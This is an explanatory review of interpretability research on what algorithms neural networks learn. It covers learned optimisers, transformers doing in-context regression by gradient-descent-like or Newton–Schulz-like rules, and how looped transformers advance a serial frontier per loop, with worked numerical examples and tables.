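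Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for momentum with the fixed-point analysis described earlier. With g held at zero, the optimisers for the first three tasks each settled to a single fixed point. Near it, the linear approximation splits into independent directions, one for each eigenvalue of the Jacobian. In direction j it has the form

new v_j = β_j v_j + α_j g + constant

where β_j is the eigenvalue. This is momentum with several memory lengths at once, which other researchers had already proposed under the name "aggregated momentum".

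The equation by itself is weak evidence, because almost any smooth recurrent network has this form near a fixed point. The optimiser must also be shown to rely on those directions. In the optimisers for the first three tasks, one or two eigenvalues stood out, and moving the state along their directions shifted the plotted line just as momentum does. The clearest case was an optimiser for linear regression that performed as well as tuned momentum. Its leading eigenvalue and the associated step size matched the best settings for momentum, which can be calculated by hand. Running that one direction alone reproduced the whole optimiser almost exactly. With more training the optimiser began to outperform momentum, so the simple description applies only to a stage of its training.

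**Gradient clipping** limits the change in x when the gradient is very large. The learned optimisers did this too, as their plotted lines flattened at both ends. The Rosenbrock optimiser used the flat parts fairly often, presumably because the valley's steep sides produce occasional huge gradients. The linear regression optimiser hardly used them. The digit recognition optimiser's line turned back instead of flattening, so a very large gradient caused a smaller change than a moderately large one. This happened in several optimisers trained from different random starts, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not explain its purpose.

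**A step-size schedule** changes the step size during a run. An optimiser that receives only gradients can track time through its hidden state, which starts away from the fixed point and drifts towards it even when every gradient is zero. In the optimisers for linear regression and digit recognition, this drift made the plotted line steeper at first and then shallower, which amounts to a warm-up followed by a decay. The drift does not move x, because it runs in directions that the weights w map to zero. The other two optimisers showed no clear schedule.

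### A new mechanism for a known effect

The most unusual finding is how the learned optimisers reduce the step size when gradients are large. RMSProp, one of the standard optimisers in the comparison, does this by dividing each step by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient stays at 100, this square root settles at 100, and the effective step size is a hundredth of what it would be for a gradient of 1.

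The learned optimisers get a similar effect from the arrangement of their fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the gradient at many non-zero values and found the fixed point for each. These points formed an S-shaped curve, with small gradients in the middle, large positive ones along one arm and large negative ones along the other. All of them were attractors, so a run of large gradients of the same sign pulls the state out along an arm. The plotted line is less steep there, which means a smaller step size. As the gradients shrink, the state moves back to the middle and the step size grows again.

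In Marr's terms, this resembles RMSProp in what it computes but not in its algorithm. The two should also behave differently when gradients alternate in sign. RMSProp squares the gradient, so it treats a run of +100s the same as a sequence that alternates between +100 and −100. In a learned optimiser, alternating gradients would pull the state towards opposite arms, so the state would probably stay nearer the middle and the optimiser would keep a larger step size. Testing this would show how much the difference in mechanism affects the optimiser's steps.

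The optimiser for digit recognition was again an exception. Even with the gradient at zero, it had a line of fixed points, each with a different step size. Its state could therefore stop anywhere along the line and keep the step size it had reached. Its momentum was also spread over several eigenvalues.

This optimiser also appeared to treat parts of the digit-recognition network differently. It took larger steps in later layers, and much smaller steps for biases (constants added within a layer) than for other weights. The optimiser is not told which layer a weight belongs to, but the sizes of the early gradients differ between layers and could provide a clue. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this finding is only a correlation, and the optimiser might be responding to something else that varies with depth.

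The learned optimisers seem to combine mostly known techniques, with one mechanism that may be new. The evidence for the individual techniques is fairly good, since the plots show directly how each state affects the next change in x. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the techniques work together. They reduced only the optimiser that reproduced momentum to a short program whose steps they could compare with the network's. They suggest that it may be possible to extract such programs from the others, for example by searching automatically for simple formulas.

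## Do transformers carry out gradient descent in their layers?

Researchers train learned optimisers to replace gradient descent. A transformer trained only to make correct predictions can learn a similar procedure. Small transformers with simplified attention carry out gradient descent when they solve regression problems, usually with an extra operation that makes it much faster. The evidence that large language models do anything similar is far weaker.

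### Regression from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a trained network's ability to learn a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, if a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, a language model will usually translate the next English word into French.

Researchers study a simpler version with numbers. The prompt contains N pairs of an input x and an output y, followed by a query, which is an input without its output. All the pairs in a prompt follow one linear rule, y = w · x, but w is chosen at random for each prompt. The network can't memorise w, so its layers have to compute the rule, or something equivalent, from the examples.

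A program would normally do this by least squares, adjusting w to minimise the squared differences between w · x and y. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) pointed out that gradient descent can solve the problem without storing w. If a step changes w by Δw, the prediction for each example changes by Δw · x. Subtracting Δw · x from the example's y and leaving w at zero gives the same error, so a step can update the data instead of w.

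A single attention layer can make this revision for every token at once if its attention is linear. Linear attention omits softmax, the function that normally turns similarity scores between tokens into proportions, and uses the scores as they are. With suitable weights, the layer computes

new y_j = y_j − (γ/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_j)

which is one step of gradient descent with step size γ. The query's y starts at zero and accumulates the negative of the prediction, so the network flips its sign at the end.

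Suppose the examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, the query is x = 3, and γ is 0.2. The right answer is 6.

| Layer | Example outputs before the layer | Added to the prediction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 | 0.1 · (2 · 3 + 4 · 6) = 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 0.1 · (1 · 3 + 2 · 6) = 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1 | 0.1 · (0.5 · 3 + 1 · 6) = 0.75 | 5.25 |

A program that stored w would move it from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and so make the same three predictions.

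This construction shows only that a transformer could carry out gradient descent. To find out whether training produces it, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each. Its predictions closely matched those of one gradient step of the best size. After a simple rescaling, its weights were so close to the constructed ones that a network with the average of the two sets did equally well. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. They also applied the layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for a single use. With its updates scaled to 75 per cent, its error fell together with that of gradient descent for 50 steps.

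This is unusually good evidence because the match extends to the weights. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) also gives a theoretical reason to expect the match in one layer of linear attention. The match was worse for ordinary attention. One head could not reproduce a gradient step, but two came much closer because the second cancelled most of the distortion from softmax.

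### Faster than gradient descent

With two or more layers, the trained transformers in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments did better than the same number of gradient steps. Their layers also changed the inputs:

new x_j = x_j − η Σ_i x_i (x_i · x_j)

Von Oswald and colleagues called the gradient step combined with this change GD++. It almost perfectly matched a transformer that applied one layer twice. For a transformer with five different layers, they had to choose γ and η separately for each layer. The predictions then agreed closely, but averaging the two sets of weights no longer worked, so the evidence is weaker than for a single layer.

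The change to the inputs helps because it makes the curvature more even across directions. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space in different perpendicular directions, and its condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value. The curvature in each direction is the square of the singular value, up to a constant factor, so a high condition number slows gradient descent, as in the earlier example with curvatures from 1 to 10. GD++ multiplies a curvature c by (1 − ηc)², which reduces most large curvatures far more than small ones.

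In prompts with 25 examples, the curvatures ranged from 0.097 to 7.7, and training set η to about 0.099. One application leaves no curvature above 1.5 and lowers the smallest only to 0.095, so the greatest possible ratio between curvatures falls from about 80 to 16. Rescaling a problem to even out its curvatures is called preconditioning, and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) describes trained transformers as doing this. According to *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026), other researchers have since proved that the best looped transformer with linear attention carries out several steps of preconditioned gradient descent that adapts to the data.

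Larger transformers with ordinary attention seem to converge faster still. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer model on problems with 20 unknowns and up to 40 examples. They retrained its output step to read a prediction from each layer, then looked for the number of steps at which a known algorithm's errors were most similar to that layer's errors.

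One candidate was iterative Newton, a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature as well as the slope. It approximates the inverse of a matrix S by repeating

new M = 2M − M S M

If S is the number 4 and M starts at 0.1, M becomes 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499, approaching 1/4. The relative error starts at 0.6 and squares at every step, so the number of correct digits soon doubles each time. Gradient descent multiplies its error by a roughly constant factor at each step.

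Between layers 3 and 9, each layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder by giving half the directions 100 times the variance of the others. The trained transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. The transformer has only twelve layers, so it cannot be running plain gradient descent at one step per layer.

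This result does not establish that the transformer uses Newton's method, because BFGS, another second-order method, also progressed in step with the layers. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. Their evidence consists of predictions, with no interventions on the hidden states. They also acknowledge a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can reach second-order speed by approximating the inverse implicitly, so the evidence for GD++ is compatible with the evidence for second-order convergence.

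Other experiments suggest that transformers can calculate the answer without iterating. With a single input variable, the least-squares slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Gradient descent approximates this division by repeated multiplication and addition, but a transformer can divide directly through layer normalisation, a standard component that divides each token's numbers by their standard deviation. If a token holds the variance of x, its negative and two tiny numbers, the standard deviation of these four numbers is almost exactly the variance of x divided by √2. Normalising therefore divides the tiny numbers by the variance of x, apart from a factor of √2.

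Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, built a two-layer network that calculates the least-squares solution from a formula. The first layer subtracts the averages, and the second computes the variance and covariance and divides. In a training experiment with a penalty on large weights, the network learned the same calculation, after allowing for equivalent ways of writing the weights. Hagiwara trained it to output the least-squares answer, which may have favoured the formula. With several input variables, the formula requires inverting a matrix, which a single division can't do. Still, the result shows that successful in-context regression need not involve gradient descent.

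### Do pretrained language models do the same?

All these networks learned from prompts full of regression problems, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text and acquires in-context learning as a by-product. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results about such networks are weak evidence about language models. Even if some weights make a transformer carry out gradient descent, training on text may not find them.

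There are several reasons to doubt that language models carry out gradient descent in their layers. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed transformer weights that do so, but at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some of the weight matrices would be zero. LLaMA's own matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The construction also divides by the number of examples, and it is unclear how a language model would obtain that number. In another model, GPT-J, the weights kept changing during a period of training when its in-context accuracy hardly changed, so the ability does not depend on one precise set of weights.

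The order of the examples provides a more direct test. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. A language model reads left to right, so each example can influence only what comes after it. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of sorting news stories by topic, in ten orders. Its output probabilities varied considerably more across these orders than those of copies trained on the same examples, even with training methods that depend on order.

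They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights on the examples. On four language tasks, the two methods differed in accuracy and in which words they made likely. Fine-tuning on eight news stories gave 42 per cent accuracy, and it needed 512 to reach 69 per cent. During in-context learning, the model may mainly recognise a familiar task from the prompt and use what it learned in training, which gradient descent on eight examples cannot do.

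These results are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning equals gradient descent on a language model's own weights, but weaker evidence against gradient descent on a smaller model represented inside the hidden states. Shen and colleagues tested the second idea by fine-tuning one matrix in a single layer, and acknowledge that they could not search all the possibilities. They also acknowledge that the claim they dispute, which covers every pretrained transformer and every task, may be too strong. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected gradient descent to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

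Later work partly answers the objection by describing a prompt's effect as a change in weights. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that in a simplified setting, the examples in a prompt affect one layer exactly as one gradient step on its weights would. It presents this as proof that a model is capable of gradient descent. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends a more general equivalence to the architectures of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and others. In these architectures, a prompt has the same effect as a rank-1 change to a weight matrix, meaning the product of one column of numbers and one row.

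A rank-1 change to a layer's weights can always reproduce a prompt's effect on the layer's output. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix T, and the input is a without the prompt and b with it. Adding T(b − a)aᵀ/|a|² to T makes a produce the output that b would have produced under T. This works for any prompt, even one with no examples to learn from, such as a shopping list. A rank-1 change therefore does not show that the layer is learning from examples or following a gradient. To show that it follows a gradient, researchers would have to show that the change in a pretrained model reduces the error on the examples in the way a gradient step would.

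### One update rule under three limits

The most detailed algorithm recovered for this kind of task comes from the matrix-completion transformer whose weights Lutz and colleagues simplified to three numbers per layer. Its task includes regression as a special case, in which each row of block A holds an example's inputs and the same row of C holds its outputs, while B holds the queries' inputs and D their missing outputs. Every table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns, so the same linear rule links A to C and B to D. If each block were a single number, D would be B · C / A.

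Lutz and colleagues trained the transformer under three limits on resources. In the unconstrained version, every layer could use the whole table. In the compute-limited version, attention had to compress 18 columns to 5. In the distributed version, three attention heads stood for three machines, each holding a different part of A and B, with C and D shared by all. Weight simplification led to the same rule every time, which they call EAGLE. It consists of the four updates given earlier, with their constants rewritten in terms of η, γ and ρ:

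new A = A − ηρ · A Aᵀ A

new B = B − ηρ · B Aᵀ A

new C = C − γρ · A Aᵀ C

new D = D + γρ · B Aᵀ C

Here ρ is 1 divided by the square of A's largest singular value. The first two lines rescale the inputs of the examples and the queries in the same way. The third removes from the examples' outputs the part that the current step accounts for, and the fourth adds the corresponding amount to the answer. (The transformer's own last line has a minus sign, so it builds up the negative of D. The convergence proof uses the plus sign.)

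The limits change only the steps around the rule. The compute-limited transformer first multiplies A and B by the random projection mentioned earlier. In the distributed transformer, each machine applies the rule to its own data, and the machines then average their new versions of C and D. The heads could have exchanged all their data, but after training they passed on only the updates to the shared blocks C and D.

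These formulas reproduced the transformer's states with a mean squared difference per entry of at most 0.0006 in the unconstrained version, 0.00014 in the distributed version and 0.000014 in the compute-limited one. These differences are small, but the unconstrained transformer's own error was only about 0.001. In that version, tying the step sizes to fixed multiples of ρ changed the predictions by a mean square of 0.00035, about a third of the error. EAGLE therefore captures the main computation but may miss some corrections that training added.

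The three versions agree partly because linear attention can only add sums of products of three entries from its input, so each version had to learn some rule of this form. Training could still have produced many other rules by mixing columns in complicated ways, but in ten separate runs it reduced the matrices to a few constants.

### How quickly EAGLE converges

In one dimension, the rule with γ = 1 finds the answer in a single step. If A = 2, B = 6 and C = 5, then ρ is 1/4 and D becomes (1/4) · 6 · 2 · 5 = 15, the correct value. With larger blocks, the rule also finishes in one step in the direction of A's largest singular value. The other directions need more steps because ρ is too small for them.

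Suppose A has singular values 1 and 0.1. With η = 1/3, a step multiplies the larger one by 2/3 and at first barely changes the smaller one, so their ratio falls. The table shows how much of the error remains in the weaker direction after each step, with γ = 1. The last column shows the same for gradient descent, which does not change A.

| Step | Ratio before the step | Error left, EAGLE (%) | Error left, gradient descent (%) |
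|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 97 | 98 |
| 3 | 4.49 | 92 | 97 |
| 4 | 3.05 | 82 | 96 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 64 | 95 |
| 6 | 1.52 | 36 | 94 |
| 7 | 1.18 | 10 | 93 |
| 8 | 1.04 | 0.7 | 92 |
| 9 | 1.002 | 0.002 | 91 |

Gradient descent would need about 1,060 steps to reach EAGLE's final error. The ratio first falls by about a third per step. Once it is below 2, its distance from 1 shrinks faster and faster.

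Lutz and colleagues prove that this happens in general. With η = 1/3 and γ = 1, the number of steps needed to bring D within ε of the right answer grows no faster than

log κ + log log(1/ε)

apart from constant factors and a term for the size of the numbers, where κ is the condition number of A. Raising κ from 100 to 10,000 adds only about 11 steps, and doubling the number of correct digits adds about one.

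The theorem applies to the recovered algorithm with well-chosen constants, but the trained transformers used different ones, about 1 for η and 1.9 for γ. If η were exactly 1 for a given A, the first step would erase A's strongest direction. This rarely happens, because the trained weights cannot adjust ρ to each prompt. Training fixed ρ to suit roughly the largest A in a batch, so the effective constants are smaller for most prompts. For an A with 58 per cent of the maximum size, they are 1/3 and 0.63. Lutz and colleagues attribute occasional jumps in the training error to unusually large matrices, which fits this explanation. Four layers are also too few to show the fast final phase on hard problems. Even with the theorem's constants, four steps would reduce a condition number of 1,000 only to about 200.

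In tests on 240-by-240 matrices with a condition number of 10,000, the recovered algorithm, EAGLE, needed about 100 times fewer iterations than conjugate gradient, a standard iterative solver. But each EAGLE iteration multiplies whole matrices together, while conjugate gradient only multiplies a matrix by a few columns. At this size, an EAGLE iteration takes about 240 times as much arithmetic, so conjugate gradient still uses less overall. Standard direct solvers, which do not iterate, take about as much arithmetic as a few EAGLE iterations, whatever the condition number.

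EAGLE compares better with gradient descent when data are spread over several machines and communication is the main bottleneck. Gradient descent sends messages of the same size but needed 10 to 100 times as many rounds. The number of rounds EAGLE needs depends on how much of the problem each machine's data cover. If some directions appear on only a few machines, progress in those directions is slow, however well each machine conditions its own data. Compressing 240 columns to 30 cut the time per iteration from 21 to 5 milliseconds, but the number of iterations grows in proportion to the compression, here eightfold. Whether EAGLE is a usable new algorithm therefore depends heavily on the setting.

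### Gradient descent or Newton–Schulz?

EAGLE and GD++ are the same rule with the rows and columns of the table exchanged, which also swaps the roles of B and C. Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that von Oswald and colleagues had found the update for predicting a single number, but reject describing it as preconditioned gradient descent.

One of their reasons is that gradient descent adjusts a parameter, and the transformer has none. It turns one table of data into another, and nothing in its training mentions a parameter W. They also say that the older description separates the work into two phases, first conditioning A and B and then taking one gradient step, whereas the trained transformer does both in every layer. Finally, they point to the similarity between the update of A and the Newton–Schulz iteration. If one rescales A after each step so that its largest singular value stays at 1,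 the update with η = 1/3 becomes

new A = ½ (3I − A Aᵀ) A

which is a standard formula of that family. They therefore describe EAGLE as a Newton–Schulz conditioning loop around direct prediction.

The argument about parameters is the weakest, because Lutz and colleagues themselves give an equivalent version of EAGLE that has one:

new W = W − γρ (W A − B) Aᵀ

This is a gradient descent step for fitting W A to B, with A and B changing between steps as before. At every step, W C equals EAGLE's D. Descriptions with and without W therefore make identical predictions, and choosing between them is like choosing between revising w and revising the examples' outputs. The description without W is closer to what the network stores. Lutz and colleagues had to add bias terms to a transformer's attention to make it output W itself.

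Their objection to separate phases is sound, but it does not apply to GD++ as von Oswald and colleagues wrote it, because GD++ also changes the inputs and outputs in the same layer. In the worked example, eight steps of pure conditioning followed by one gradient step would leave an error of 0.34 per cent, compared with 0.002 per cent when every step does both. The hidden states after each layer would also differ, because pure conditioning leaves D at zero until the end.

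The comparison with Newton–Schulz is accurate but can mislead, because the iteration that Fu and colleagues compared with their transformer has a different limit from the formula for A. Their iteration refines an estimate of a matrix's inverse, so for the number 0.1 it approaches 10. The formula for A drives every singular value to 1, so 0.1 approaches 1. A itself never becomes an inverse, though the two methods are closely related and converge equally fast near the end.

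Newer evidence supports the emphasis on conditioning. In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with softmax attention on systems of 15 equations. The median condition number of XXᵀ, where X holds the coefficients, fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer, although the training rewarded only predictions. Each layer multiplied the coefficients and the right-hand sides by the same matrix, so the solution stayed the same while the system became easier to solve. The pattern of errors across layers resembled that of neither gradient descent nor conjugate gradient. However, the researchers had built random rotations into every layer to make the weights easier to read. These rotations discourage any method that depends on particular coordinates, so an ordinary transformer might learn something else.

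The name given to EAGLE affects what people expect of it. Someone told only that a transformer does gradient descent would expect about 1,060 steps in the worked example instead of nine. The name also affects where researchers look for precedents and guarantees, and which extensions they try. Researchers who think of it as gradient descent might replace the squared error with another loss, while those who think of it as Newton–Schulz might use the conditioning on its own, without any prediction task. "Gradient descent with conditioning at every step" would describe both parts of the rule accurately.

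## Does each loop of a looped transformer carry out one step of an algorithm?

In small looped transformers trained on tasks with known steps, each loop often advances the solution by a steady amount. That amount depends on how many loops the network had in training, and can be half a step, one step or four. Nobody has shown anything comparable in looped language models.

A looped transformer need not carry out one step of an algorithm in each loop. It could compute the answer in its first few loops and then leave it unchanged, or gradually improve a rough answer to the whole problem. It could also use its loops as an ordinary deep transformer uses its layers, with no fixed relation between loops and steps. The assumption that loop t performs step t is natural because every loop applies the same update rule, and it underlies the hope that a looped model can solve harder problems by running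 longer.

### Fixed points and cycles in language models

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) ran four looped language models for 128 loops and measured how far each layer's output was from its final value. The models were Huginn, Ouro, Parcae (770 million parameters) and a small Llama model that other researchers had converted to loop. The outputs settled quickly in every model except Ouro, which had only four loops in training and kept drifting.

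A settled model can still change its state within each loop. Suppose the first layer of a two-layer block turns h into h/2 + 3 and the second halves its input. Starting from 0, the first layer outputs 3, 3.75 and 3.94 in successive loops, and the second outputs 1.5, 1.88 and 1.97. These outputs approach 4 and 2, so the state ends up alternating between two values. Blayney and colleagues prove that whenever a whole block reaches a fixed point, the output of every layer in it becomes constant from loop to loop. Geiping and colleagues had earlier seen some tokens in Huginn whose states circled or drifted steadily instead of settling. Such tokens are rare, at about 0.02 per cent on school maths problems without a system prompt, though the figure depends on the thresholds for detecting them.

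Once the state stops changing between loops, each layer attends to the same tokens in every loop, because the change in its attention pattern is at most a constant times the change in its input. Ouro's attention patterns stayed similar for eight loops but drifted when it ran for longer.

Feeding the input into every loop and limiting how much of the old state carries over both help a model settle. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 loops, multiplying the old state by a fixed number ρ in each loop. With ρ = 0.25, the model's predictions remained stable when it ran for more loops than in training, but with ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

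Blayney and colleagues also compared the layers in a loop with those in an ordinary transformer. In an ordinary transformer, layers at different depths tend to do different work. Some mainly mix information between tokens, and the last ones refine the next-token prediction. They scored each layer's mixing from 0, when a token attends to only one other, to 1, when it attends equally to all available tokens. They then correlated the scores across one loop, including any layers that run only once, with those across an ordinary transformer.

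| Model | Average correlation with an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|
| Converted Llama | 0.89 |
| Parcae | 0.81 |
| Ouro | 0.47 |
| Huginn | −0.24 |

The converted Llama inherited its layers from an ordinary transformer, so its high score is unsurprising, but Parcae and Ouro learned their stages while looping. In Ouro, the early layers of each later loop undo the previous loop's preparation for output before the stages begin again. Huginn is the exception, probably because it rescales its state at every layer, which prevents the very large values that seem to cause these stages.

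A looped transformer that repeats the same stages in every loop could be running an algorithm, since every step of gradient descent also does the same kind of work. But if the model converges by loop 10, it cannot be carrying out a 30-step method at one step per loop.

### The search for a hidden chain of thought

Language models solve many problems better when they write out intermediate results, which is called chain of thought. A looped model might instead compute these results internally, one after another. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Huginn, using arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1. They told the model to give only the answer and ran it for 16 loops.

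They read the hidden state with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate state as if it were the last. This ranks every token by how likely the model would be to produce it at that point. They also tried a "coda lens", which first passes the state through Huginn's two closing layers. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result 6 should rise to the top of the ranking before the answer 7.

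On the 67 suitable questions that Huginn answered correctly, the tokens for the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in rank during the first few loops, with the answer generally ranked higher. Around the sixth loop the order reversed in most examples, which could mean that the model was re-evaluating its answer. Lu and colleagues did not explain the reversal and concluded that there was little evidence of a chain of reasoning.

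The two lenses also disagreed. The coda lens gave digits for the output of the last of Huginn's four looped layers, while the logit lens gave words such as "friendships". For the output of the first looped layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "clarification". A researcher who used only one lens on one layer could easily conclude that the state contained no numbers.

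Running Huginn for more loops did not make up for the lack of written reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent with 4 loops to 4.9 per cent with 32, then stayed flat up to 256. When Huginn could write out its reasoning, it reached 24.9 per cent under the same strict scoring. This is good evidence that Huginn's loops do not replace a written chain of thought, but weaker evidence that they contain no steps at all, because Lu and colleagues made no interventions and a model may have memorised the answers to very short sums.

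*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, a later paper, tracks and edits the unstated concept "Italy" as models solve a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In Ouro, each loop ends in a state that the output layer can read, and the next loop rebuilds the concept from that state. Edits had to span all the remaining loops to work, because each loop tended to restore the original content. Huginn keeps the concept readable across its loops by continually recomputing it from the input, and edits worked only within a window of about two loops. Both patterns look more like repeated reconstruction than a chain of new results, though a riddle like this needs only a short chain.

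### Why measurements of late loops are uninformative

Two obvious ways to test whether each loop carries out a step are to skip a loop and see whether the answer gets worse, and to compare successive loops and see whether they do the same thing. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither test can reveal an algorithm once the state has reached a fixed point.

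If a network's state stops changing at loop 10 of 32, skipping loop 20 has no effect, because that loop's input and output are the same. Loops 20 and 21 also look identical by any measure based on their states, attention patterns or Jacobians. Both results would be the same whether the first ten loops carried out ten distinct steps or the first loop did nearly all the computation. This is also approximately true when the state has almost stopped changing, provided that the update rule shrinks small differences between states.

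Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 64 small looped transformers that either track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or add one to a binary number. All were perfect at the lengths used in training, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. In the 50 networks that solved enough longer inputs to test, skipping one loop never made a correct answer wrong. Similarity between loops was also nearly unrelated to success on longer inputs.

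Likewise, the stable attention patterns in Huginn and the converted Llama show that the models settle, but not what they do before settling.

### Convergence time

Zhang and colleagues therefore measure when each part of the answer is finished. For an input of length n, the convergence time τ(n, i) is the first loop from which the output decoded at position i no longer changes. The largest value over all positions, τ_max(n), is the time the whole answer takes. They compute it only for inputs the network solves, so failures do not distort the result.

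How τ_max grows with n distinguishes types of procedure. For a shortcut, or for refinement of the whole answer at once, the number of loops stays about the same at every length. A parallel scan works like the pairwise addition described earlier, but for every position at once, and its time grows with the logarithm of n. Serial work, in which each position waits for the one before, takes time proportional to n. The table gives ideal values, assuming a shortcut that takes three loops.

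| Length n | Shortcut | Parallel scan | Serial, one position per loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 16 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 32 | 3 | 5 | 32 |
| 64 | 3 | 6 | 64 |

To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues trained networks that could not see digit i until loop i, which forces serial work. Convergence time grew by exactly one loop per digit, as expected. However, an output can become readable after the network has computed it, so convergence time is only an upper limit on when the network finished the computation. They draw conclusions about mechanisms only where interventions support those conclusions.

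### A moving frontier

The main experiments use running products in a group. The network reads a list of operations and must output, at every position, the combined effect of all the operations so far. For addition modulo 60, the list 20, 50, 10 should give 20, 10, 20. Other versions use reorderings of four or five objects. Every intermediate result has a known correct value.

Several methods were possible in theory. A transformer of fixed depth can use a shortcut for addition modulo 60 and for reorderings of four objects. Most theorists expect that no such shortcut exists for reorderings of five objects, but a parallel scan would still need only about log₂ n loops for a sequence of length n. A network could also refine all the positions together.

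The networks that learned to combine reorderings used none of these methods. They solved the list from left to right, and the boundary between solved and unsolved positions, which Zhang and colleagues call the frontier, advanced by a constant number of positions v in each loop. This speed was close to

v ≈ n_tr / T_tr

where n_tr is the length of a training input and T_tr the number of loops allowed for it. A network that had 16 loops for 32 operations learned to solve two positions per loop. The table shows the results for reorderings of four objects in the smallest networks, which had about 1.6 million parameters. The last column gives the share of a list of 64, twice the longest training length, that the frontier solved with 2.5 times the usual number of loops.

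| Loops allowed for n operations | Speed needed | Median speed measured | Share of 64 positions solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 55 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 98 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 19 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | 0 |
| about log₂ n + 3 | varies with n | 2.00 | 33 |

With two loops per operation, each loop completed about half a step, and with n/4 loops, each completed four steps. Loop t performed step t only when training allowed exactly one loop per operation. Across 23 networks, the speed grew as the required speed to the power 0.98, with a margin of error of 0.04.

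The law has limits. When the required speed varied with length, as in the last row, the networks learned a compromise speed that was too slow for the longest lists. On a group of 60 reorderings of five objects, the speed reached only about 2.5 when training required 4. On counting 1s, the speed never fell below one position per loop, presumably because combining a few bits at once requires nothing extra. Zhang and colleagues note that they have not shown that faster solutions are equally easy to learn, so they present the law as an observed regularity, not as proof that training favors the slowest adequate method.

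Retraining provides further support. When networks that solved one position per loop were trained further with only about log₂ n + 3 loops, their speed rose to 2.0 for the group of 60 and 2.4 for reorderings of four objects. All eight networks kept the method. Learning it from scratch is unreliable, since only 8 of 22 networks learned the group of 60 that way.

The full set of 120 reorderings of five objects was harder still. Networks learned it only after a longer first stage of training on single pairs, but all ten then succeeded. The group of 60 is just as hard in theory, so the obstacle seems to have been the number of pairs they had to learn.

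### Patching the frontier

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the frontier was more than a pattern in the decoded outputs by replacing the state at one position after one loop and letting the remaining loops finish. The replacement damaged only later positions that the frontier had not yet passed. The boundary between damaged and undamaged positions moved at the speed they had already measured for the frontier. This is much stronger evidence than the decoded outputs, because it shows that unsolved positions depend on the earlier results while solved ones no longer do.

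In most of the networks tested in the same experiment, a corrupted result behind the frontier stayed wrong in at least 95 per cent of cases. One network trained on the group of 60 repaired all but 2 per cent of such errors. It also replaced results transplanted from another input with the correct ones for the current input. Two networks can therefore share a frontier and run at a similar pace, yet differ in whether they store each result once or keep restoring it.

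Zhang and colleagues attribute the serial method to weight sharing because earlier researchers found that ordinary transformers learn parallel methods on such tasks. Their comparison supports this only in part. Among networks of equal depth and size, those with shared weights did better than those with separate layers, but they reached only 21 per cent accuracy on 64 reorderings of four objects, against 15 per cent for separate layers. This difference in how well the networks learn is little evidence of which method they use.

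### When extra loops help and when they hurt

If the network has a serial frontier, it should fail at the end of the list when it has too few loops, and adding loops should fix the failure. The table shows average accuracy per position, in per cent, on lists of 32 operations.

| Task and loops in training | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops | 48 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorderings of four objects, about log₂ n + 3 | 38 | 69 | 97 | 85 | 78 |
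| Reorderings of five objects, n | 13 | 26 | 51 | 99 | not given |
| Addition modulo 60, about log₂ n + 3 | 53 | 75 | 74 | 12 | 5 |

The first group of networks used about 8 loops for this length in training, and doubling that number corrected their answers at almost all the late positions. The second row almost exactly matches the prediction that a network solving one position per loop would solve 12.5, 25 and 50 per cent of the list with 4, 8 and 16 loops.

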